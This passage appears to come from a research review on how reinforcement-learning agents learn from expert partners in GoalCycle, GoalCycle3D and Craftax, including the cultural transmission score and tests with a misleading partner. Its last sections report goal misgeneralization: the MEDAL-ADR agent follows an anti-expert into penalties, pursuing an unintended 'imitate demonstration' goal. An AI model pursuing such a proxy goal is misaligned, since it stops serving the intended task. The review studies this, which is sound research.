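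The argument applies only to episodes in which the beginner earns nothing. If it happens to follow the expert onto a rewarded tile, the gradient is no longer 0 and following becomes more likely. That probably explains why plain reinforcement learning was enough for Borsa and colleagues. Their agents lost no points for wandering and sometimes found the goal by accident, more often when they were near the teacher. The early GoalCycle run in which the beginner couldn't see the tiles is also consistent with this explanation. The network described in the 2020 post had outputs only for the policy and the forecast, with nothing extra to draw attention to the experts, but the beginner still learned to follow very reliably. Because it couldn't see the tiles, it couldn't easily avoid them, so its rewards would have kept varying with how closely it followed.

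### Predicting the next observation

Ndousse and colleagues got around the problem by giving the network a second task that doesn't depend on reward. They added layers that take the network's internal summary of what it has seen, together with the agent's action $a_t$, and predict the next picture $\hat{s}_{t+1}$. The error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual pictures:

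$$L_{\text{aux}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left|\,s_{t+1}-\hat{s}_{t+1}\right|$$

If an expert opens a door in view of the agent, the next picture contains an open door, and the prediction error stays above 0 until the network can predict it. The agent has no access to the expert's actions or observations, and nothing labels the expert as another player. But the expert appears in the picture, so an accurate prediction has to include where it will go next. The layers that make the prediction share their input with the layers that choose actions, so the policy can use whatever the network learns about the expert.

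This prediction loss does not reward the agent for going where the expert goes. Imitation learning, by contrast, trains a network directly to choose the expert's actions. An agent with the prediction loss still chooses its actions for reward, so if following a partner brought little reward in training, it could learn not to follow. The loss suits a test of what an agent has learned from confounded rewards because it makes the partner easier to notice, while the agent still learns from rewards how to use the partner.

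In the main experiment, beginners trained beside two experts on the three-tile grid, with a penalty of 1.5. A full run lasted about 1.5 million episodes of 250 steps. Ndousse and colleagues repeated each condition with five random seeds, which determine a run's starting weights and layouts.

| Training condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Alone, with prediction loss | All runs stop after one tile, for a score of 1 |
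| With experts, no extra loss | All runs stop after one tile, for a score of 1 |
| With experts, reconstruction loss | Better than plain agents, but below the prediction loss |
| With experts, prediction loss | Most runs beat the experts |
| With imperfect experts, prediction loss | Better than training alone, and one run in five beats its experts |
| Imitation learning from the experts' own records | Below most runs with the prediction loss |

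The first two rows show that neither the loss nor the experts were enough alone. The reconstruction loss helped less. It trains the network to reproduce the current picture instead of the next one, which encourages it to encode where the expert is but not where the expert is heading. (A figure caption attributes the runs that beat the experts to the reconstruction loss, but the main text attributes them to the prediction loss, which fits the other results better.) The averages combine runs that reached the experts' level with runs that learned nothing. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a partner, but five seeds per condition are too few to show much about how reliably this happens.

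Bhoopchand and colleagues also found that an extra loss was needed in GoalCycle3D. Theirs trains the network to predict the partner's position. Without it, the agent scored zero on average over ten seeds, even with an expert present.

According to Ndousse and colleagues, a beginner can beat the experts it learned from by waiting and watching while an expert explores, then following once the order is clear, so that the expert incurs the penalties for mistakes. The possible gain is small. A perfect expert incurs the penalty of 1.5 in half of all episodes, so waiting can save the beginner at most 0.75 points in penalties per episode on average. But the waiting shows that these agents had learned to follow selectively, because an agent that copied every move would have repeated the expert's errors. They could have used either the time elapsed or the expert's colour to decide when to start following.

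### The same score from two different policies

Ndousse and colleagues tested the agent from one of the successful runs at intervals without any experts, and this gave the most useful result for the question of confounding. Early in training, the agent did well alone, so it had learned to find the order for itself. After about 500,000 episodes, its score with experts was still rising, but its score alone began to fall. By the end, it followed the experts when they were there and didn't explore when they weren't. Training had made the agent much more of a copier, but this didn't show in the training score, which only went up.

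The change makes sense given the rewards. With experts always present, an agent can avoid losing reward to its own exploration mistakes by waiting and following them. Training also didn't penalise the agent for losing the older skill.

Ndousse and colleagues then continued training the agent from about 500,000 episodes, with experts in only a quarter of the episodes. The agent could still solve the three-tile game alone, and it still followed experts when they were available. It also outscored agents that had only ever trained alone, though this is a weak comparison because those agents had stopped at one tile. The comparison follows a single run, so it illustrates the effect more than it measures it.

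In a four-sphere game on a small, empty field, the agent of Bhoopchand and colleagues went through these stages in the opposite order. It first learned to follow the expert bot, then to remember the circuit after the bot had gone, and finally to find the circuit by experiment without the bot. It never learned to experiment when it trained without an expert from the start, so following seems to have been a step towards finding the rule. The order probably differed because DeepMind's expert came and went during training episodes, so an agent that could only follow lost points whenever the expert was away, while the experts in the GoalCycle run never left. Whether an agent learns to copy or learns the rule can therefore depend on how often its partner is absent in training, even when the game and the rewards hardly differ.

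### Moving to new environments

Ndousse and colleagues also moved their trained agents, without further training, to three environments with new experts. One was GoalCycle with four tiles. The other two, a four-room grid of 17 by 17 squares and a maze of 19 by 19, were larger and had walls and a single goal to find.

Agents that had learned from experts did well in all three. Agents trained alone did poorly, and so did the imitation learners, which scored below the original three-tile experts every time. Imitation learning had fixed the experts' behaviour, faults included, in the weights, and it didn't suit the new layouts. The agents with the prediction loss had learned to use whichever expert was present. In the maze, Ndousse and colleagues also added two players that moved at random, and these agents still did better than the alternatives.

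These results are good evidence that the agents had learned a general way of using a partner. They don't show that the agents could find a hidden rule, because a competent expert was present in all three environments and an agent that only copied would also have passed. The four-tile results point towards copying. The original three-tile experts could find an order from rewards, but they did very badly with four tiles even though four-tile experts were playing beside them. The beginners they had taught did better, and the obvious source of the extra points is the new experts. The random players are also a weak test of selectivity, because they don't lead anywhere in particular and would seldom have had the colour of a successful player.

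### Copying an action on an unfamiliar object

Following a partner along a path is a fairly simple form of copying. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) tested a harder one, in which the agent has to copy what its partner does to an object. Their environments are small grid rooms where the agent earns a reward for eating an apple. In the imitation test, the agent first makes eye contact with a scripted peer. The peer then uses an object correctly, for instance by pushing it or switching it on, eats the apple that appears, and puts everything back. The agent then has to do the same. If it uses the object incorrectly, the object locks and the agent can't get the apple for the rest of the episode.

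The agents trained on boxes, switches, levers, marbles and generators, and were tested on a door, which they had never seen. Every agent received a bonus for seeing varied things within an episode, with a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. At a weight of 1, the agent was good at making eye contact but often failed to get the apple, even in training. At 0.25, it solved the training problems perfectly but ignored the peer. The agents did not do well with the door at any of the three weights.

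The agents failed here for a different reason than in GoalCycle. In training, each kind of object always needed the same action, and the agent could see which object it was facing. It could therefore store the five object-action pairs in its weights, so the peer's demonstration added nothing, as expected from the tabular argument. A designer could make the demonstration useful by randomizing the correct action for each kind of object in every episode.

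Another test by Kovač and colleagues supports this reading. The room held two objects of the same kind, only one of which gave access to the apple, and the peer pointed to the right one. The agent needed this information and learned to use the pointing, with a success rate of 95.2% on the training objects. But when the peer pointed to one of two doors, the rate dropped to 45.2%, about what guessing would give. The agent had already learned to open doors in a version with a single door and no peer, but it couldn't combine that skill with following the pointing. Hiding information got the agent to rely on the peer only for the kinds of objects the peer had pointed to in training.

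### Newer environments

The most direct successor to GoalCycle is Multi-Agent Craftax, a Minecraft-style game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight off monsters. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), one of whom also worked on GoalCycle, introduced it in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*. An agent gets a point for each of 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, and many achievements depend on earlier ones. The environment can run 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor.

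Ye and colleagues first trained experts, then trained a new agent among them under several conditions. In the solo condition, the experts were still there but the agent couldn't see them. Keeping them there matters because players can use crafting tables that others have built, so removing the experts would also have removed their tables. In the half condition, the agent saw the experts for the first 50 steps of each episode.

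| What the agent could see | Achievements, no extra loss | Achievements, prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts for the whole episode | 14.44 | 15.44 |
| Experts for the first 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| No experts | 15.44 | – |

The experts averaged 15.84 achievements, and the margins of error were between 1.3 and 1.8. Seeing an expert therefore brought no measurable gain, with or without the loss that had worked in GoalCycle. Because agents were trained separately in each condition, these figures measure whether a visible expert helps an agent learn the game, not how much a trained agent relies on its partner.

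Ye and colleagues suspect that distance is the cause. The players drift apart during training, and the prediction loss covers only players within view. When they rewarded agents for staying close to one another, the agents did so but reached fewer achievements, probably because they explored less and gathered fewer materials.

Another possible explanation is that agents had almost nothing to gain from watching the experts. An agent that never saw an expert scored only 0.4 achievements below them, well within the margin of error. The experts also knew nothing comparable to GoalCycle's order. The steps for making a pickaxe are the same in every episode, so an agent can learn them once and keep them in its weights. The result shows that a rich world with skilled players isn't enough to produce learning from others. It is weaker evidence that the GoalCycle method would fail in a rich world where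 the experts knew something that changed from one episode to the next.

The agents in this game benefited from one another without copying, by using each other's crafting tables. In a group of four, agents used their own table less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A researcher who only compared scores with and without other players could easily mistake this benefit for social learning. GoalCycle avoids this problem because its players leave nothing behind for others to use.

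*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) approaches the subject from the study of human learning. It simulates agents that search for rewards, either alone or while observing an expert, in an environment whose layout can change. The agents don't try to infer what the expert wants or believes. The simulations test whether simple forms of learning from others can still give agents knowledge of the environment that they can use under new conditions, rather than just a route to repeat.

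*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) makes watching a separate choice. Participants must find out which of several wizards holds an amulet, and they can explore for themselves or use a step to observe another player. In one experiment, they choose between two experts, and only the one they are watching moves. In another, the other players differ in experience, and a novice knows no more about the amulets than the participant does. Each decision to watch is recorded, so a researcher can see whether a participant prefers the player who knows something, whereas in GoalCycle the researcher has to infer from an agent's path whether it is using its partner. A reinforcement learning agent could also have watching as one of its actions.

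## Measuring how much the agent depends on its partner

An agent that scores well beside an expert may need that expert all the time, only at the start of an episode, or not at all. Researchers can find out which by freezing the agent's network and running the agent on the same unfamiliar task three times: with the expert present throughout, with no expert, and with the expert present for the first half only. DeepMind's GoalCycle3D team combined the three results into a *cultural transmission score* (CT).

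### Three runs and one number

In effect, Bhoopchand and colleagues average the agent's two scores with an expert, subtract its score without one, and divide by the expert's own score:

$$\text{CT}=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{\text{full}}+A_{\text{half}}\right)-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

$E$ is the number of points the expert earns in an episode. $A_{\text{full}}$ is the agent's score with the expert present for the whole episode, $A_{\text{solo}}$ is its score in a solo trial, and $A_{\text{half}}$ is its score when the expert disappears halfway through. Dividing the agent's scores by $E$ makes them comparable across tasks, because scores are lower in a large field than in a small one.

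Suppose the expert earns 40 points. Five kinds of agent would then get these results:

| Agent | $A_{\text{full}}$ | $A_{\text{solo}}$ | $A_{\text{half}}$ | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, remembers nothing | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 40 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| Follows and remembers, both imperfectly | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0.75 |
| Finds the rule alone | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Can do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

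The pure follower earns 40 points when the expert stays throughout. When the expert leaves halfway, it earns 20 points before the departure and none after. The average of these two scores is 30, which is 0.75 of the expert's 40. An agent that has some memory but follows less accurately can get the same result. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* acknowledges this weakness of the score.

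The two zeros are a bigger problem. A rule learner and an agent that never earns a point both have a CT of 0, and only their raw scores tell them apart. This matters in practice. Ye and colleagues computed CT for their Craftax agents and got −0.056 without the prediction loss and −0.010 with it, both within the margin of error of 0. But even the agent that never saw an expert did nearly as well as the expert, so it was far from helpless. (Their CT compares separately trained agents, whereas DeepMind's describes one fixed agent.)

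A real rule learner would have a CT slightly above 0, because it loses some points by experimenting when it is alone. In the four-sphere game, an ideal learner makes two thirds of an error per solo episode on average. Each error turns a gain of one point into a loss of one, so its expected score is about 1.3 points lower. With an expert score of 40, that gives a CT of about 0.03.

CT is also not a scale that runs from independence to dependence. A pure follower that learns to remember needs its partner less than before, yet its CT rises from 0.75 to 1. If it then learns to find the order alone, its CT falls to 0. For an agent that matches the expert both when the expert stays and when it leaves halfway, the formula reduces to

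$$\text{CT}=1-\frac{A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

so the score depends entirely on how well the agent does alone.

An agent with a CT of 0 may still follow its partner. It might be able to find the order alone but follow any partner it sees, because following helps it avoid the occasional error. Its three scores would all be 40, like those of an agent that ignores every partner. The GoalCycle agent that Ndousse and colleagues retrained with experts in only a quarter of its episodes behaved much like this. CT measures how much an agent gains from a partner that is right, so we can't use it to determine whether the agent would stop following one that is wrong.

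The DeepMind team computed CT in two ways. For the *training CT*, the system ran one episode per condition each time it drew new task settings during training. For the *evaluation CT*, the team averaged over hand-picked tasks that it had kept out of training, with recordings of a human player as the expert. Reports of CT should also include the three raw scores, since the average can hide very different kinds of behaviour.

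### The ingredients of MEDAL-ADR

The agent DeepMind studied most closely, MEDAL-ADR, is named after the components of its training: memory (M), an expert (E), dropout (D), an attention loss (AL) and automatic domain randomisation (ADR). The memory is a 512-unit LSTM, and the expert is the scripted bot.

*Expert dropout* means hiding the expert from the agent's sensors for part of an episode. In training, the expert switches between visible and hidden with a small probability $p$ at each step, so each visible or hidden stretch lasts $1/p$ steps on average. According to Bhoopchand and colleagues, $p$ started at 20/1800 (an average stretch of 90 steps) and could range from 2/1800 (900 steps) to 40/1800 (45 steps). An agent that can only follow earns little or nothing while the expert is hidden, so dropout encourages it to remember the circuit. In the half condition of the CT test, the expert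 disappears at the midpoint of the episode.

The *attention loss* trains the network to keep track of its partner. Extra layers take the output of the agent's memory and its current action, and predict the partner's position relative to the agent. The loss is the distance between the prediction $\hat{p}_t$ and the true position $p_t$, summed over the three coordinates:

$$L_{\text{attention}}=\left\lVert \hat{p}_t-p_t\right\rVert_1$$

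The network never receives the expert's true position, so it has to infer that position from the LIDAR. The loss is zero whenever the expert is hidden. Unlike the prediction loss in GoalCycle, which is for predicting the next image, this loss is for predicting the expert's current position. According to the preprint, the team also tried past and future positions, but the current position worked best.

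*Automatic domain randomisation* starts training on a narrow range of tasks and widens it as the agent improves. OpenAI had used the technique to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. In GoalCycle3D it controls seven settings: the size of the field, two measures of how bumpy the ground is, the densities of two kinds of obstacle, the bot's speed and the dropout probability $p$. The system regularly tests the agent at the edge of each range. If the training CT there is above 0.85, the range grows by one step, and if it is below 0.75, the range shrinks by one.

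Bhoopchand and colleagues then removed ingredients and retrained the agent, with ten random seeds for each version. They tested the first four changes in the table on five spheres in small fields with few or no obstacles, and the last two in larger fields with many obstacles.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No expert, and so no dropout or attention loss | Score 0, CT 0 |
| No memory | Score 0, CT 0 |
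| No attention loss | Score 0, CT 0 |
| No dropout, so the expert is always visible | Faster early learning, but lower CT |
| Full range of tasks from the start | About half the CT of MEDAL-ADR |
| Hardest tasks from the start | Hardly learns |

The first three versions had a CT of 0 because they scored nothing under any condition. CT alone would not have distinguished them from perfect rule learners.

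The version without dropout is the most informative about copying. Its expert never left during training, so the agent could earn points faster at first by following, but it came to depend on having the expert in view. It had the same memory network as the full agent and received the same rewards for correct visits, but remembering the circuit never earned it anything extra during training.

The DeepMind team trained a simple classifier to detect from the agent's memory whether the expert was present. It was accurate for agents trained with the attention loss, and it relied on only a few of the 512 memory units. For the agent trained without the loss, the classifier did poorly and no unit stood out. The team also found a unit that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere. According to the preprint, its activity was weaker when the agent was penalized while alone, but an expert's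 presence cancelled this effect. That suggests the network encodes penalties and processes them differently when a partner is present, although the evidence is a handful of plotted episodes.

Some of the ingredients may matter less in simpler environments. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, trained agents on a grid of 7 by 7 squares, where the goals form a long sequence instead of a repeating circuit. Their agents learned from an expert without any extra loss. Each episode consisted of several trials with the same layout and sequence, and the researchers faded the expert out gradually. With $K$ trials numbered from $k=0$, the chance that the agent could see the expert at any step was

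$$p_{\text{obs}}=1-\frac{k}{K-1}$$

so the expert was always visible in the first trial and never in the last. In tests, an earlier agent replaced the expert. Scores usually dropped slightly in the last trial or two, when the learner was mostly or entirely on its own. Cook and colleagues take this to mean that the agents could recall most of the sequence but still relied somewhat too much on demonstrations.

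### Four phases in a simple world

The DeepMind team also trained an agent with memory, dropout and the attention loss on an easy task of constant difficulty, with four spheres in a small, empty field. This agent learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the order by itself. The training CT and the score together show when each change happened.

In the first phase, the agent explored the field and learned to move, but its score improved little. In the second phase, it began to follow the bot, and its CT rose to 0.75, the value for a pure follower. In the third phase, CT approached 1 while the score kept rising, because the agent continued the circuit after the bot had disappeared. In the fourth phase, CT fell back towards 0 but the score continued to rise.

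By the fourth phase, the agent had learned to experiment. It tried spheres, worked out the correct circuit from the rewards and then repeated it without needing the bot. It also collected points more efficiently than the bot. Without the score, this phase would look like a return to the first.

This is the clearest evidence from GoalCycle3D that training can produce a rule learner. It also shows that copying and rule learning can be stages of a single training run, so any conclusion about which one an agent does applies only to the saved version the researchers tested. However, neither the preprint nor the later paper reports the important test of whether the agent that reached the fourth phase would repeat a wrong demonstration. The published examples of an agent doing so come from MEDAL-ADR.

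### Why a wider range of tasks prevented the fourth phase

In another run, the team automatically varied only the size of the field. Training began in fields 16 metres wide, and the agent went through the first three phases as before. Once the training CT passed 0.8, the upper limit on the field's width grew one metre at a time until it reached 37 metres. CT stayed above 0.7 for the rest of the run, and the agent never entered the fourth phase.

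The preprint's explanation is that following helps only as long as the expert knows something the agent can't easily find out for itself. When the task stays easy, the agent eventually learns to find the order, and the expert loses its advantage. If the tasks keep getting harder, the agent always faces some in which following is still the better choice.

A larger field might make an agent less willing to risk penalties to learn the order of the spheres, because the later rewards are discounted more. In a 32-metre field with four spheres, the bot scored about 20 points. If the episode lasted the usual 1,800 steps, the bot reached a sphere about every 90 steps and took about 360 steps to complete a circuit. With DeepMind's discount factor, a reward 360 steps away counts for only about a ninth of an immediate one. In a field half as wide, a circuit would take roughly half as long, and a reward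 at the end of it would count for about a third.

The team deliberately kept the agent out of the fourth phase to study learning from others. MEDAL-ADR's training widened the range of tasks only where the agent was benefiting strongly from the expert. The team then picked the version to analyse partly by requiring an average training CT of at least 0.80, which an independent agent would have failed to reach. The agent's dependence on a partner is therefore partly a result of what the researchers selected for, and we can't infer from it how often reinforcement learning would produce such an agent without that selection.

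### Two correct orders, one demonstrated

CT shows that an agent does better with an expert around, but not why. The partner's presence might simply prompt the agent to start visiting spheres, and the agent might then find the order on its own. To check this, the DeepMind team borrowed a test that Dawson and Foss used with budgerigars in 1965. The experimenter chooses a task with two equally good solutions, shows one to half the animals and the other to the rest, and records which one each animal uses. If the animals mostly use the solution they saw, they must have learned something from the demonstration.

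GoalCycle3D suits this test because it rewards the circuit in both directions. The team ran pairs of episodes in which the bot walked the same circuit in opposite directions, then counted the circuits the agent completed correctly. Over 1,000 trials, all of these circuits went in the direction the bot had shown.

If the bot only signalled the agent to start, about half of the circuits should have gone the other way. The result rules that out for this agent. The direction must have come from the bot, since nothing else in the task favoured one direction. If the trials were independent, the true rate of exceptions is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

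The result doesn't show that the agent is a copier in the sense used here. A rule learner could also follow the expert for the first circuit to avoid errors, and it would then have no reason to reverse direction, because the other direction gives no more reward. The test also counts only complete, correct circuits, so it leaves out what the agent does when it makes a mistake.

Research on human imitation offers another control for this environment. In the experiments in *Are there dedicated neural mechanisms for imitation?* (2023), some participants learn a sequence from a video of a hand, and others from a "ghost" display, in which a moving frame marks each item and nobody appears. A version of GoalCycle3D could light up the spheres in the correct order without showing a partner. If MEDAL-ADR ignored the lights, that would suggest it had learned to use other players specifically, though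 it might also just be unfamiliar with lights.

### Recall and unfamiliar tasks

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested how long the agent remembers a demonstration by running episodes of ten 900-step trials. The expert was present only in the first trial, and the spheres and their order stayed the same throughout. MEDAL-ADR kept scoring in the second trial and did well for several more. The comparison agent, trained without dropout, could not continue once the expert had gone. The pattern was the same whether the expert was the bot or a recorded human. Since training episodes lasted only 1,800 steps, MEDAL-ADR remembered the circuit for longer than it had ever needed to in training.

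For tests on other kinds of task, the team used a *normalised score*, which is the agent's points over 1,800 steps, with the expert present for the first 900, divided by the expert's points over 900 steps. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing gets 1, and one that also remembers perfectly gets 2. A rule learner would also get close to 2, so a score near 2 is evidence of memory only for an agent that fails in solo trials, as MEDAL-ADR does.

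The agent followed its partner and remembered circuits in most of the fields the team tried, including some outside the training range. Its performance declined as the fields grew, and its score fell below 1 when the ground and the obstacles were both much harder than in training. With five spheres, the number used in training, it remembered circuits with any number of crossings. It also remembered well with four spheres, and with six if the circuit had no crossings. With six spheres and many crossings, it still followed perfectly but no longer remembered everything.

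The agent's ability to remember therefore failed before its ability to follow, which suggests that it depends more on a live partner as the task gets harder. An agent that passes a recall test on five spheres may behave as a pure follower on six, so a measurement of dependence holds only for the tasks tested.

The preprint also describes tests with a bot whose movements contained random noise, which the agent had not encountered in training. The agent could identify and remember the circuit with up to 30% noise, and it still benefited from following the bot at 50%. Beyond that, the bot's own path was no longer good enough to solve the task. The noisy bot was still heading for the correct spheres, so these results don't show how the agent responds to a misleading expert.

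### A route or an order

When MEDAL-ADR continues a circuit alone, it may be repeating either a route across the ground or an order of colours. Only remembering the order counts as knowing the hidden rule, because a route stops being useful once the spheres move.

Studies of imitation in people and other animals have long separated the two. In the 2023 paper's "cognitive task", participants select pictures in a certain order, such as pear, pliers, basketball. In its "spatial task", they select locations in a certain order, such as bottom, top right, centre left. *Neural responses when learning spatial and object sequencing tasks via imitation* (2018) cites evidence that children's abilities to copy these two kinds of sequence develop differently. *Social learning in humans and other animals*, a 2014 review, describes macaques that learned to touch images in a rewarded order, whatever movements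 this required. Copying an order without copying the movements is called cognitive imitation.

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the expert disappears, which would show whether the agent has stored the expert's route or the order of the colors. The test would be easier to interpret if the spheres swapped places instead of moving to new ground, because an agent on its old route would still enter a sphere at every stop. Suppose the expert has walked red, green, blue, yellow, white. The experimenter can rearrange the spheres so that the same walk passes red, blue, white, green, yellow. None of these steps is correct in either direction, so an agent that repeats the route loses a point at every sphere after the first. An agent that stored the order keeps earning points along a new path. A rule learner that had stored only the route would lose points at first, then recover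 once it had worked out the order from the penalties.

Some rearrangements would not work because they leave the old route correct, at least in one direction. This is true of one in twelve random rearrangements of five spheres and one in three of four spheres. These arrangements are useful as a control. If each sphere moves one place along the circuit, an agent following either a stored route or a stored order still earns full points. If an agent fails this control, the sudden movement, which it never saw in training, probably disrupted it.

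No one has reported this test on MEDAL-ADR, but *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* reports similar simulations. Learners searched a 10 by 10 grid for rewards, first for ten episodes with an expert present and then for ten without one. One type of learner sometimes moved towards the expert and stored only a value for each move in each square. When the expert left, its score fell sharply, to below that of a similar learner that had never had an expert. It had learned little about squares away from the expert's path. Another type moved towards the expert in the same way but also learned which square each move leads to, so it could plan new paths. Its score kept improving after the expert left, and it still did well when the researchers shifted the starting positions by one square.

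The comparison with MEDAL-ADR has limits. These learners continued to update their stored values after the expert left, while DeepMind froze its agent's weights. The first type of learner also collapsed when only the expert's presence changed, whereas MEDAL-ADR passes that test. But the two types of learner followed the same kind of expert under the same rule and still stored different things. The same could be true of two GoalCycle3D agents with identical CT scores.

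## Testing with a partner that leads to penalties

A copier and a rule learner would both follow a correct partner, so the tests described so far can't show which of the two MEDAL-ADR is. The decisive test uses a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The researcher changes only the partner's sequence of visits and keeps the layout, the hidden order, the frozen network and the partner's way of moving the same. An agent that follows this "anti-expert" loses a point on every visit after the first.

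### What each kind of agent would do

The researcher should write down the predictions before running the test. Suppose, as in the opening example, that the rewarded order is red, green, blue, yellow, white, and the partner visits red, blue, white, green, yellow. Each step takes the partner to a sphere that isn't next to the one it just left in the rewarded circuit. The table shows ten visits by each kind of agent.

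| Visit | Copier enters | Copier's total | Rule learner enters | Rule learner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1 | red | 1 |
| 2 | blue | 0 | blue | 0 |
| 3 | white | −1 | green | 1 |
| 4 | green | −2 | red | 2 |
| 5 | yellow | −3 | yellow | 1 |
| 6 | red | −4 | white | 2 |
| 7 | blue | −5 | red | 3 |
| 8 | white | −6 | green | 4 |
| 9 | green | −7 | blue | 5 |
| 10 | yellow | −8 | yellow | 6 |

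The copier gains one point at its first visit and loses one at every later visit, so its total after $k$ visits is $2-k$. The visit after an error is also penalized, because the partner's step from the wrong sphere is wrong too.

The rule learner leaves its partner after the penalty at blue. It finds that green is next to blue and that red is next to green, then has to guess between yellow and white. Here it guesses wrong, but it works out the order from that second penalty and makes no more mistakes.

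A third possibility is that an agent responds to the penalties but can't work out the order. It could then leave its partner and avoid the spheres, which would keep its score near zero. The researcher should therefore record both the score and how often the agent enters the same spheres as its partner.

Over a full episode the differences are large. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that their bot scores 23.5 points on a five-sphere circuit, which is 23 or 24 visits, since the bot makes no errors. A copier that made as many visits behind an anti-expert would finish at −21 or −22. The exact figure depends on the layout, because the wrong route may be longer or shorter than the right one.

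The copier also receives enough information early on to stop losing points. The penalty at blue means that red and blue are not neighbours in the circuit. The penalty at white means that blue and white are not neighbours either, so blue must lie between green and yellow. The penalty at green rules out white and green as neighbours, so white must lie between yellow and red. Only one circuit fits these constraints, so an agent that could reason from its penalties would know the whole order after four visits behind the anti-expert.

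### Choosing the wrong order

A random wrong order makes a poor test because most wrong orders are partly right. Five spheres allow twelve circuits if direction is ignored. The table groups them by how many of their five steps they share with the rewarded circuit.

| Correct steps per lap | Number of circuits | Follower's points per lap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | +5 |
| 3 | 5 | +1 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 |
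| 0 | 1 | −5 |

Only one of the eleven wrong circuits makes every step a mistake. On five of them, an agent that follows its partner still gains a point per lap, and slightly more on the first lap because the first visit always earns a point. An agent that stayed with such a partner might be making a reasonable choice, especially if it couldn't find the order alone.

Shah and colleagues define their anti-expert as a bot that always goes to an incorrect next sphere. With five spheres, this rule almost completely determines its route. The bot always has two wrong choices, and one is usually the sphere it has just left. Returning there would earn a reward of 0. If the bot never turns back, it must follow the fully wrong circuit in one direction or the other.

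The test doesn't work as well with four spheres. Each sphere then has only one non-neighbour, so a partner that has just made a wrong step must either go back, for a reward of 0, or make a correct step. A follower therefore can't lose a point at every visit, and five is the smallest number of spheres that allows the full test.

### The first wrong demonstrations

The GoalCycle3D team tried wrong demonstrations on MEDAL-ADR. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* plots one episode for each of four conditions.

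| First 900 steps | Last 900 steps | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| No partner | No partner | Failed to solve the task |
| Partner on a correct route | Partner on an incorrect route | Followed the partner throughout |
| Partner on a correct route | No partner | Continued the correct route |
| Partner on an incorrect route | No partner | Continued the incorrect route |

The second and third episodes are the most useful to compare. Both begin with a correct demonstration, which lets the agent store the rewarded route. The agent keeps earning points by using this route after the partner disappears, but if the partner stays and switches to a wrong route, the agent follows it and loses points. It could have avoided this loss without any exploration by continuing to follow the stored route, as it does when alone.

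In the fourth episode, the agent repeats a route that has already lost it points, even though it no longer has a partner to follow. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the agent just moves towards any player it can see. Even when penalised, the agent stores what its partner did and later reproduces it.

These are single episodes, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it does it. The preprint also describes the wrong route only as incorrect, without giving the number of correct steps it contained. When Bhoopchand and colleagues published the work in 2023, they left out one of the four episodes, in which the partner turns wrong midway. The omission is unfortunate because that episode best separates a failure to explore from a failure to stop following.

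### A noisy guide

The team ran tests in flat, empty fields 23 metres wide with a noisy bot that was clumsy but not misleading. MEDAL-ADR could follow the bot with up to 50% noise and remember the circuit with up to 30%.

The two thresholds probably differ because noise makes it harder to separate the bot's intended visits from its detours. The agent has to do this to remember the circuit, but to follow the bot it only needs to know where the bot is now.

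To distinguish a copier from a rule learner, the test needs a partner whose errors are systematic, so that following it loses points on average. Tolerance of noise does not distinguish them, because an agent that left a noisy bot after its first mistake would usually do worse than one that stayed.

### Expert, random partner and anti-expert

A different group at DeepMind ran the larger experiment. Edward Hughes, a member of the GoalCycle3D team, told Shah and colleagues about the agent's behaviour. Nobody had designed the agent to fail in this way, and *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes the example as found "in the wild".

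Shah and colleagues paired MEDAL-ADR with three scripted partners: an expert, a bot that acted at random, and an anti-expert. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, on fields 32 metres wide with five spheres and both kinds of obstacle. The partner stayed visible for the whole episode, whereas in training it had appeared and disappeared. The pairing with the expert controls for this change, since the expert stayed visible too.

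The agent kept following its partner when that partner was the anti-expert. It scored far below a random policy and would have done much better by standing still.

The random partner helps separate the effect of a useless guide from that of a harmful one. An agent that had only lost its source of information should do about equally badly with either partner. If it scores much lower with the anti-expert than with the random partner, it is using the anti-expert's route, because a harmful route can only lower its score if it takes that route.

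The agent received its own last reward as an input throughout, so every penalty reached the network. It couldn't directly observe the partner's losses, because its LIDAR doesn't detect the scores that human observers see above each player's head. Its own penalties were therefore the main evidence that the partner was a bad guide.

The 100 seeds varied the episodes, but the trained network was the same in all of them. The result is therefore good evidence of how this agent behaves across many layouts, but little evidence of how often the same training would produce such an agent, particularly since the team had chosen this version partly for its high cultural transmission score.

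### Was following the agent's goal?

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent as competently pursuing the goal "follow the red agent", red being the partner's colour in the animation. The longer paper's summary of its examples gives the unintended goal as "imitate demonstration". The second description fits better because MEDAL-ADR repeated the last demonstration after the partner had left, as an agent that imitates demonstrations would. An agent whose goal was to follow would have had nothing to do.

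The result seems less strange if one separates two meanings of "reinforcement learning agent", as a reader's comment on a 2019 post about alignment experiments does: an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and an agent that tries to maximise its reward. MEDAL-ADR was trained by reinforcement learning, but the anti-expert experiment suggests that it doesn't try to maximise its reward, at least when it has a partner.

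Saying that MEDAL-ADR has the goal of imitating is useful because we can use it to predict what the agent will do in new situations. An agent with that goal should reproduce a demonstration with new obstacles, after delays and even when doing so leads to penalties, and MEDAL-ADR did all three. This is the best reply to the objection that the word "goal" adds nothing, since any consistent policy scores well on some task and a simple reflex could produce the same path. The claim doesn't require anything more, because the first section defines a goal as a summary of behaviour.

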